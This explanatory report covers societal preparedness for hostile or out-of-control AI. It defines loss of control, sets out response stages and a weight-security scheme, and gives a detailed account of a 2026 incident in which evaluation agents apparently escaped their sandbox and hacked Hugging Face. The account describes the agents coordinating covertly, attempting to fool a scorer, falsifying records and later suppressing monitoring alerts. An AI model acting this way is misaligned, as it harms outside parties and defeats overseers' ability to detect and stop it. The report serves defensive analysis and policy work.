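# How prepared societies are for hostile superhuman AI, and what defence would require

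## What counts as a hostile AI emergency

A hostile AI emergency is a crisis in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts against people and nobody, including its maker, can readily stop it. In "CyberChain Reaction", a scenario published by the researchers Kalra and Boudreaux in 2025, an AI system locks human administrators out of the computers behind critical services. Hospitals, ports and other infrastructure slow drastically. Engineers take machines offline, but the system resists removal and recovery is slow. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, count this scenario among the few in the literature that are concrete enough for their cost to be estimated.

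Most work on AI safety aims to prevent a hostile AI emergency. Gruetzemacher points out in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) that very little of it concerns what to do once one happens. Somebody has to notice the trouble, find its cause, decide what to switch off, remove the system and get hospitals running again.

### Hostile AI, loss of control and superintelligence

Hostile AI, or rogue AI, means an AI system that acts against human interests outside the control of its developers and users, whatever the cause. The suspected cause is often misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes the possibility that people cause it by deliberately releasing systems built to act with great independence. The definition does not require ill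 will. In an October 2025 speech quoted by the House of Lords Library, Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, said that AI "may never 'mean' us harm", but that ignoring its potential to cause harm would be reckless. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* traces the intrusion to misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks.

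*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that talk of rogue agents leads investigators to focus on the model's behaviour instead of the managers who decided how to build and test it. That is a good objection to using "rogue" as an explanation, but the word is still useful for describing what defenders face in the first hours. A company can also be fully answerable for a system that it no longer controls.

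Loss of control has a more formal definition, though not a settled one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, applies the term to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which the Singapore Consensus keeps. The 2026 wording clearly covers a crisis that people could end only by accepting severe losses, whereas the earlier wording left this unclear.

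Other bodies define loss of control more broadly. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a statement from 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, likewise considers only whether humans can reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers call the Hugging Face attack the first real-world case of loss of control. They have a strong case under the broader definitions, but probably not under the Safety Report's, because the immediate consequences were limited.

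Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Some writers use "loss of control" only for such systems, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whose definition Stix and colleagues cite, requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The opening scenario supports Russell's broader view, because the system there needs skill with computers and some access to critical services but could be mediocre at everything else. Superintelligence is the hardest case to defend against, and planners who wait for it would miss many emergencies that are easier to defend against.

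### How bad, and how hard to reverse

The Safety Report's definition covers cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" and cases where it is "impossible". Gruetzemacher's scheme for managing such incidents first divides them into these two kinds. If regaining control is extremely costly, people need a plan for stopping the system, getting rid of it and rebuilding during the crisis. If it is impossible, a response plan is useless, and only measures already in place can help. One example is a shutdown mechanism for power stations that people operate by hand and no software can override. Such precautions would not prevent an AI system from slipping out of control, but they would make regaining control extremely costly instead of impossible. Which kind of emergency a society faces therefore depends on how well it has prepared as well as on how capable the AI is.

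"Impossible" need not mean extinction. Gruetzemacher includes futures in which people survive but have permanently lost their say over what happens.

Stix and colleagues divide the field by degree. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 with enough detail for an estimate of economic damage. They then sorted the outcomes by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). Three degrees came out of this:

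- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to stop. A coding system wiped a company's entire production database after instructions to change nothing. OpenAI's Operator agent, which a user had asked only to find the cheapest option, went ahead and bought it.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. The opening scenario belongs here, because the engineers do get the systems back in the end.
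- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as an event can be. The example that Stix and colleagues give is human extinction.

The threshold between the first two degrees is about $1.4 billion in losses. It comes from a 2011 exercise in which the US Department of Homeland Security set $1 billion in losses as the point where a cyberattack on data becomes a national-level event; Stix and colleagues adjusted the figure for inflation. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were bounded loss of control and four were strict. None was a deviation, and the least costly came to about $30 billion. Stix and colleagues conclude that deviations should not count as loss of control, though some may be early warnings of it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's short summary of the work, argues for distinguishing the degrees because governments that conflate them will overreact to small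 failures and prepare too little for serious ones.

The scheme is rougher than its graph suggests. Stix and colleagues had no separate measure of persistence, so they used the same economic estimate for both axes, which puts every scenario on one diagonal. The graph therefore doesn't fit incidents that do little damage but are nearly impossible to remove, or devastating ones that end within an hour. Both matter a good deal to emergency planners, because removing the first kind takes patience and hospitals must be able to run without their networks during the second. The degrees are best read as terms for how serious an incident is.

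### Accident or adversary

Severity alone does not determine how responders should act, because two equally damaging incidents can unfold in quite different ways. Gruetzemacher divides the cases where control is recoverable into adversarial and accidental ones. In an adversarial case, an advanced system works to undermine human control. The standard example is an agent that seeks power because power is useful for whatever goal it has. In an accidental case, no system is working against anyone. Many AI systems may interact faster than people can supervise them, or compete automatically for a resource such as electricity or cash in financial markets until it runs short. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the compatible argument that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

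Breaking the connection that feeds an accident of this kind ends it, so the suitable tool is a circuit breaker, an automatic cut-off that trips at a preset limit and resets quickly. An adversary keeps working against the response, so Gruetzemacher recommends an escalation ladder, a planned series of increasingly severe steps, each authorised at a higher level and kept in place until responders verify that the threat is gone.

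Gruetzemacher also counts slow dependence as an accident, in which people hand so many decisions to AI over years that they lose the skill, or the collective will, to take them back. This fits the scheme badly because a circuit breaker has to trip at a particular moment, and such a gradual decline may have no moment that anyone could identify.

A harder problem is telling hostile action from an accident while an incident is under way. Gruetzemacher concedes that the framework offers no method for this, and describes a mixed case in which AI systems embedded across several kinds of infrastructure produce something that looks hostile but arises from complexity alone. Operators who mistake an adversary for an accident will restore the affected systems and give it another chance to attack, while those who mistake an accident for an adversary may keep essential networks down for days as they search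 for an opponent that does not exist.

### Why an intelligent adversary is different

Emergency planners have long experience with floods, epidemics and computer viruses. Flood water follows the terrain, and a high enough dyke holds even if its design is public. A biological virus changes through mutation and selection, but it cannot learn the quarantine rules and plan around them. Ordinary malware follows instructions its author wrote in advance, and once analysts understand a sample, they can usually recognise other copies until a person rewrites the code.

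A capable hostile AI could adapt as people responded to it. It might also anticipate obvious countermeasures and prepare for them. A step that worked in one incident could therefore fail in the next, and a detailed public plan might help the attacker as well as the responders.

A hostile AI could also copy itself. A trained model consists largely of its weights, which are a file of numbers. Anyone or anything with that file and enough computers can run the whole model, so shutting down one copy would achieve little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* assembled mixed evidence on self-copying, all published before December 2025. In one laboratory study, researchers presented a model with what they said were its own code and weights, and it copied them to new servers. But models of that period could not reliably complete other necessary steps, such as passing the identity checks for renting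 cloud computers.

Some incidents could also unfold faster than people can make decisions, as Gruetzemacher notes. An official who must approve a shutdown may learn of the problem too late for it to help, so at least some decisions would have to be made in advance.

The Safety Report lists persuasion among the capabilities relevant to loss of control, along with deception and the ability to infer what people believe and want. Because people operate technical barriers, a system behind a sound barrier might still convince an employee that the alarm was false, or that reconnecting the system was the only way to save a patient.

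Each of these traits has a precedent. Computer worms copy themselves at machine speed, and human criminals adapt and persuade. But responders have not yet faced an opponent that combines all four at a high level.

Experts disagree about how close AI has come to causing loss of control. In late 2026 AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps by using software, accounts or machines, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. According to the journalist Le Poidevin, the July 2026 preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. The Safety Report's judgement that current systems could not cause loss of control rests on older evidence, from a time when agents regularly failed at long tasks. By September the UN panel had concluded that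 the Hugging Face attack combined all three conditions that could lead to loss of control: the agents had a goal that nobody intended, they were able to act on it, and their surroundings left them room to do so. The panel did not predict a severe case, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 experimental studies and found loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence and not an estimate of probability. The studies mostly used artificial settings and tested no model from after mid-2025.

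### The stages of response

Plans for a hostile AI incident take their outline from ordinary computer security. In 2012 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide that divides the response to a computer incident into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Gruetzemacher draws much the same sequence from recent work on AI incidents: detection, verification, containment, neutralisation and recovery.

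Detection means noticing that something is wrong. In the opening scenario, the locked-out administrators would soon notice, but by then the AI would already control the infrastructure. An earlier warning would have to come from people or software monitoring the AI itself, which may be hiding what it does.

Verification means establishing whether the alarm is real and what caused it. It includes attribution, working out who or what carried out an attack, which can take much longer than detection. Hugging Face, for example, had gone to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. How much certainty responders need depends on what they intend to do next. Isolating one server on a suspicion does little harm, but Gruetzemacher calls for extremely high confidence before a widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure, while acknowledging that such confidence may not be available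 quickly.

Containment stops the system from acting or spreading, usually by cutting off something it depends on, such as computers, networks or power. The AI may survive containment. Neutralisation removes it so that it cannot resume. NIST calls this stage eradication, and in an everyday incident it means deleting the malicious software and fixing the vulnerability that let it in. A hostile AI may have left dormant copies elsewhere, and if officials lift the restrictions before finding them, they will face roughly the same emergency again. Officials could begin recovery while the AI is only contained, but it would be slower and more painful because some restrictions would have to stay.

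Recovery means restoring services and repairing the damage, including any caused by the shutdowns. It can be the longest stage even when the earlier ones go well. Gruetzemacher imagines an agent in a data centre that writes and distributes malware exploiting many previously unknown software flaws. The operators catch the agent and terminate it without touching any outside infrastructure, but the malware has already spread, and terminating the agent doesn't repair the infected machines.

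## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and how it was handled

The attack on Hugging Face tested most of these stages on real systems. It began while OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an AI agent receives software with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a secret string, the flag. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated computers without direct access to the internet. OpenAI had left off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to measure their full ability.

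The agents got out through a server that supplied them with software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the agents had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

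### From the first warnings to the disclosure

The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report, and the times are in UTC.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other messages on the package server and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Made themselves administrators of the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff let the test continue |
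| 4–7 July | Crashed the server with heavy traffic | Staff found the break-in, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Nobody responded |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut them out |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
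| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert came at 12:03; staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected the two incidents, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

OpenAI's staff had three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The team that saw the messages in May also saw an agent using the internet without permission. In June, responders traced the alert to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. By 5 July the agents had taken control of the server. Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The leaders in charge of that response did not know how significant the messages were, and treated the incident as a flaw in a server. Testing resumed on 7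 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight.

A likely reason for the calm is that ExploitGym is a hacking test. Staff who trace suspicious activity to such a test have an innocent explanation for it, even when the activity has gone well beyond the task.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and had the cloud company Modal lock them out of a customer's machine that they were using as a staging post. Only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves, but it did not yet know that the agents were involved. Its investigators discovered the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. Tracing the attack to OpenAI took a week after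 it ended and required evidence from both companies.

Disclosure was quicker. OpenAI (2026) published a first notice on 21 July, the day after it made the connection. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face published a 23-page account in late July with contributions from OpenAI, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own notice. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August.

### What the agents were after

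Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to establish what the agents had done and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote as they worked.

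OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them communicated on the board, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Much of the trouble started with tasks that may have no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the board were among those 198. Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting anything. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They searched Hugging Face for clues to how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check,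 so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI's first notice described the aim of the attack as stealing test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attackers mainly sought information about the scorer, though the two motives overlapped. They had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour. Of these attackers, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely.

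Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. One hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Hugging Face's defenders could not see any of this, and whether the attack came from a criminal or a badly designed test, they would have had to revoke the stolen credentials and shut the intruder out.

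Their success was partly due to luck. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them but do not know which one. Activity had therefore fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

The three investigators describe the weaknesses of their work at length. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and could not rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, apparently in small trials of ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions was lost except where they note it.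 The counts of agents and messages seem more reliable than the account of motives, because the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them.

### The break-in at OpenAI

An alert about its own computers finally prompted OpenAI to respond. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in readable storage. The agents used these to regain administrator access to the package server, then took control of a cluster of research computers.

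By 14:43, more than two and a half hours after the alert, agents were reading 956 stored secrets. These included credentials belonging to the OpenAI cybersecurity monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. At 16:48 an agent created another administrator account. Staff began stopping the tests 49 minutes later, five and a half hours after the alert.

This was a mild case of incomplete neutralisation. Shutting the agents out of Hugging Face did not remove what they had left behind at OpenAI, so new agents could continue from there. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. They then blocked ExploitGym completely and began rebuilding the cluster. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down everything running the research model and closely related models, but it had missed one version, which it shut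 down on 29 July. Finding them all took ten days, even though OpenAI ran the systems itself.

Wijk and colleagues did not examine these events, which were outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. The account relies on OpenAI and the advisers it hired, including the security company CrowdStrike.

### OpenAI's new response procedure

Before the incident, OpenAI used AI monitors to read the reasoning of many of its models during training and coding work, but its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that these monitors did not run on the evaluations involved. The company now requires them for all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also tightened its sandboxes and paused some training. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still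 on hold in late August.

A monitor that finds something worrying notifies security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page them at any hour. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a system to end evaluations when nobody answers a page, and eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

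The 30-minute limit is the most valuable of these changes, because doubt is now a reason to stop. After the alert of 19 July, it would have required a pause at about 12:33, two hours before the agents were reading OpenAI's secrets. It is less clear that it would have helped in June, when staff knew the alert was genuine but judged the activity acceptable. To prevent that mistake, OpenAI needs firm rules about which behaviour must stop even during a hacking test. OpenAI says it is writing them, along with rules on who may halt a run and who may approve a restart.

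OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents reached the internet three days before the breach and discussed what they were doing quite openly in their written reasoning. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitors in its review better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the deployed monitors share those improvements, their success on this incident is weak evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar one. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, so it is hard to know whether staff would take each page seriously.

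Paging staff earlier would not have guaranteed an earlier stop, given how they handled the warnings they did receive. Later evidence indicates that agents can also interfere with the alarm itself. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the lawsuit describes a disclosure by OpenAI in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

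### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests.

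The state argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance and breaches California's Unfair Competition Law. According to Xinhua, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation.

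OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports and the stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

No court has ruled on the allegations. The claim about missed signs is strong, because OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It remains strong even though other labs face the same challenge. Whether the attack was "entirely foreseeable" is harder to assess. After May, OpenAI had good reason to expect that agents would get onto the internet again, but less reason to expect hundreds of them to organise an attack on another company using flaws that nobody had known about.

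The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's technical report says its own alert came first, on 19 July, and the exchange with Hugging Face followed the next day. In both accounts, OpenAI learned only a week after the attack ended that its agents had attacked another company.

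### What a hostile system would change

OpenAI could end the incident by stopping programs on computers it controlled. Its account describes no attempt by the agents to copy their model's weights to outside machines, where no rule about pausing tests could have stopped the model. The agents also made little effort to deceive people. The falsified records were meant for the scorer, and investigators could read the reasoning that described the falsification. When Hugging Face cut the agents off, one concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait. A hostile system would have reason to hide its plans and look for another way in.

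These agents went from one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours, even though they got in one another's way and misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. A 30-minute decision is fast enough to be useful against an attack at that pace, but it might not be against a system that needed only minutes.

The incident makes current AI look more dangerous than it usually is in one respect, because OpenAI ran the agents without the instructions and controls it uses in its commercial products. Its later experiments found that these safeguards can make attacks on out-of-scope systems more than 100 times rarer.

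Nobody has established how much more damage the agents would have done if it had served their purpose. METR wants independent investigators to study that question after such incidents, and to find out how training produced the behaviour. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Wijk and colleagues had six days to investigate, and their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover either question.

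## Protecting AI models and tracking the computers that can run them

To survive a shutdown like OpenAI's in July, a hostile AI would need a copy of its weights on computers outside its developer's control, and enough computing power to run them. A thief who plans to misuse a model needs the same two things.

According to the research organisation RAND (2024), weights are valuable because a thief who has them can skip the vast amounts of data, expertise and computing power needed to train a leading model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The thief still needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but may be able to infer it from them. When the report was published, running a model like GPT-4 cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

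As the July agents showed, attackers can do harm without copying any weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's model Mythos Preview through access given to a contractor. A developer can close accounts and shut down its own computers, but it cannot reach a copy of the weights on someone else's machine. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly.

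### Five security levels for weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. It then defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
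|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access records, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, encrypted transfers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that lets staff use weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
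| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of weights while the model runs, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Extra effort in one area does not make up for a weakness in another. Excellent software will not protect a model's weights if an employee takes a bribe or a forgotten copy sits on a less secure server.

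The limit on outgoing data is especially useful against a hostile AI. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while its answers are mostly text and take up very little space, so a limit can let the answers through and still make theft slow. At one megabyte a second, copying out one terabyte would take more than 11 days. The limit works equally well whether a spy, an employee or the model itself is copying the weights. It is harder to set for a public product, which sends text to millions of customers, than for a research cluster. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

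The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The SL4 and SL5 measures are therefore educated guesses about what would work. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

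### Where developers stand

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the security of model weights as a component common to the safety policies of twelve companies. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, points out that the companies' actual levels of security are not public.

Outsiders have to estimate AI companies' security levels (SLs). The watchdog project AI Lab Watch, in its post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, guesses that OpenAI is slightly above SL2 and accepts Google DeepMind's claim to have reached that level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly SL3 in 2026. On either estimate, a determined state could probably steal the models' weights.

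Anthropic (2026) reports that it has applied a security standard called ASL-3 to its relevant models since May 2025. The standard is meant to protect model weights from non-state attackers, and the measures Anthropic lists include two-person authorisation and limits on outgoing data. Just before it had to meet the standard, the company narrowed it to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state has compromised, a change that Anthropic (2026) describes as minor. AI Lab Watch presumes that Anthropic could not meet the earlier version. The exclusion is a serious gap in a defence against hostile AI, because a capable model working inside a company has more in common with a sophisticated insider than with an outside hacker.

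Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security of roughly SL4 across the industry for more dangerous models, including those that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons and those that could automate AI research. Anthropic does not commit to SL4 on its own. It argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a stronger argument against pausing alone than against improving security alone, since better security makes a company's weights harder to steal whatever its competitors do. But one company's improvements achieve less if a thief can steal a similar model from a less protected competitor.

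In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built an extremely secure prototype of its main systems and run work in it to measure how much productivity was lost. It had not focused on equally strong physical security. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon and to finish most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. In May, it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

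The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists, is drafting a standard for the highest security level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, want developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion. Their design puts all work on protected models in a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the model weights stay in enclaves, which are smaller zones that run only tested and signed code and physically limit outgoing data. Each enclave occupies a single site. Data transfers above that limit must travel on encrypted disks, which may rule out training one model across several sites.

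Parts of this design do not exist yet. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation still depends on the host computer's processor, and chip makers do not plan for physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether companies can vet staff well enough without government help. They count a misaligned AI as an insider threat, but their first draft has no measures specific to it because they think defences against states address many of the same risks. That is plausible for isolation and data limits, but background checks on employees do nothing about a model that has to be inside the enclave to run.

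In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Sella Nevo, who leads RAND's AI security work, explains that top states can spend billions of dollars and combine hacking with physical break-ins and insiders. RAND has advised the US government and frontier developers on building data centres that could withstand such attacks. In an essay for the think tank IFP, Nevo also proposes a national sprint towards SL5.

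Even perfect security for a model's weights would not protect the know-how used to produce them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some techniques. A rival who learned them would still need a great deal of computing power to train a comparable model, which is one reason to track large computers.

### Tracking large computing resources

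Governments could require cloud companies to check who their customers are, require companies to report very large computing jobs, and keep a register of big data centres.

Cloud companies would check customers much as banks do. Before renting out powerful chips, a company would verify the customer's identity and the purpose of the work, then follow up if the customer's use of the chips did not match what they had said. These checks could obstruct an AI as well as a criminal, although newer models may pass checks that 2025 models could not reliably pass.

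Identity checks on cloud customers also matter because customers can use restricted chips without possessing them. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites Shenzhen University, which used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud service. But an identity check fails if an attacker takes over a legitimate customer's machine, as OpenAI's agents did at Modal in July, so cloud companies would also need to look for sudden changes in how customers use their machines.

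According to the Center for a New American Security's report *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above a certain amount of computation. It also required cloud companies to report runs of that size by foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Such a rule would not catch someone running a stolen model, because the model needs no further training. A one-terabyte model would fit in the memory of 13 Nvidia H100 chips, which fit in two ordinary AI servers. Governments could also require reports of heavy everyday use, but that would cover many law-abiding businesses. Reports of theft would be more targeted, because they would alert cloud companies to look for a particular model. In its proposals for US policy, Anthropic (2026) counts the unauthorised removal of a powerful model's weights as a critical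 safety incident.

A register of data centres could record each large site's location, owner and chips, and name someone able to shut it down at any hour. In an emergency, officials could use it to find the sites where a hostile AI might be running. They could easily miss a copy running on 13 chips in two office servers, but that copy could do only a limited amount of work at once. Running tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did in July, takes far more hardware. A register would therefore do more to limit the scale of a hostile AI's operations than to prevent its survival.

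Tracking burdens people who have done nothing wrong. Identity checks slow down a small company or a university group that needs chips for an afternoon. Records of who computes what can expose business plans, and thieves and governments may use the records for other purposes. A leaked register would give attackers a list of targets.

Most of these drawbacks depend on where the threshold is set. A high threshold affects few customers but misses small copies, and lowering it enough to catch them would make cloud companies monitor much of the economy. A reasonable compromise would be to set a high threshold, collect only the identities of customers above it and the amount of computing they use, and require a specific suspicion before anyone examines what a customer is running.

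### Chips that run only with a licence

CNAS proposed building the control into the chips. Every high-performance data-centre chip would contain a hardened security module to check that the chip's built-in software was genuine and up to date and that the chip had a valid licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically and could disable the chip by refusing to renew it, because the module would block the chip once the licence expired.

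CNAS was mainly concerned with smuggled chips, but the same mechanism could also deprive a hostile AI of computers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, from September 2026, calls this mechanism the "proposed ultimate kill switch".

Much of the technology is already in use. Apple uses on-chip security to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses it to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Nvidia's training chips contain secure cryptographic modules (Fist, 2024). In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the start-up Mithril Security showed how the security module of an Intel processor could restrict unauthorised use of an AI model.

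These features generally cannot withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to fix this. It suggested starting with software updates for exported chips, then making chips that show inspectors signs of tampering, and eventually making chips tamper-proof. Governments would also need a record of who owns each chip. Only a few countries would need to agree, because a small group of allies controls the supply chain for the most advanced chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) develops a related idea, a processor attached to the chip that could prove to other countries how the chip had been used and what it would be able to do. Nearly three years after the CNAS report, Axios still describes licensed chips as a proposal that needs hardening.

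Even if the module worked perfectly, chips already in use would not have it. A licence that lasted 30 days could let a hostile AI run for up to 30 days after officials decided to stop it. Shorter licences would reduce that delay, but a fault at the issuer could then quickly shut down healthy data centres, including any that hospitals rely on. The issuer would also be an obvious target, because an attacker who broke in could renew licences for hostile users or cut off everyone else. Chips could also be sabotaged before they leave the factory. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, conclude that no single technique protects well enough against tampering during design and manufacture.

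The licence also identifies only the chip, not the program running on it. An AI that had taken over servers in a respectable data centre would be using licensed chips, and the operator could stop it sooner by cutting the power or the network. Licences would help most where the operator refuses to cooperate, such as a state running a stolen model in its own data centre, but that operator also has the physical access and the time to defeat the module.

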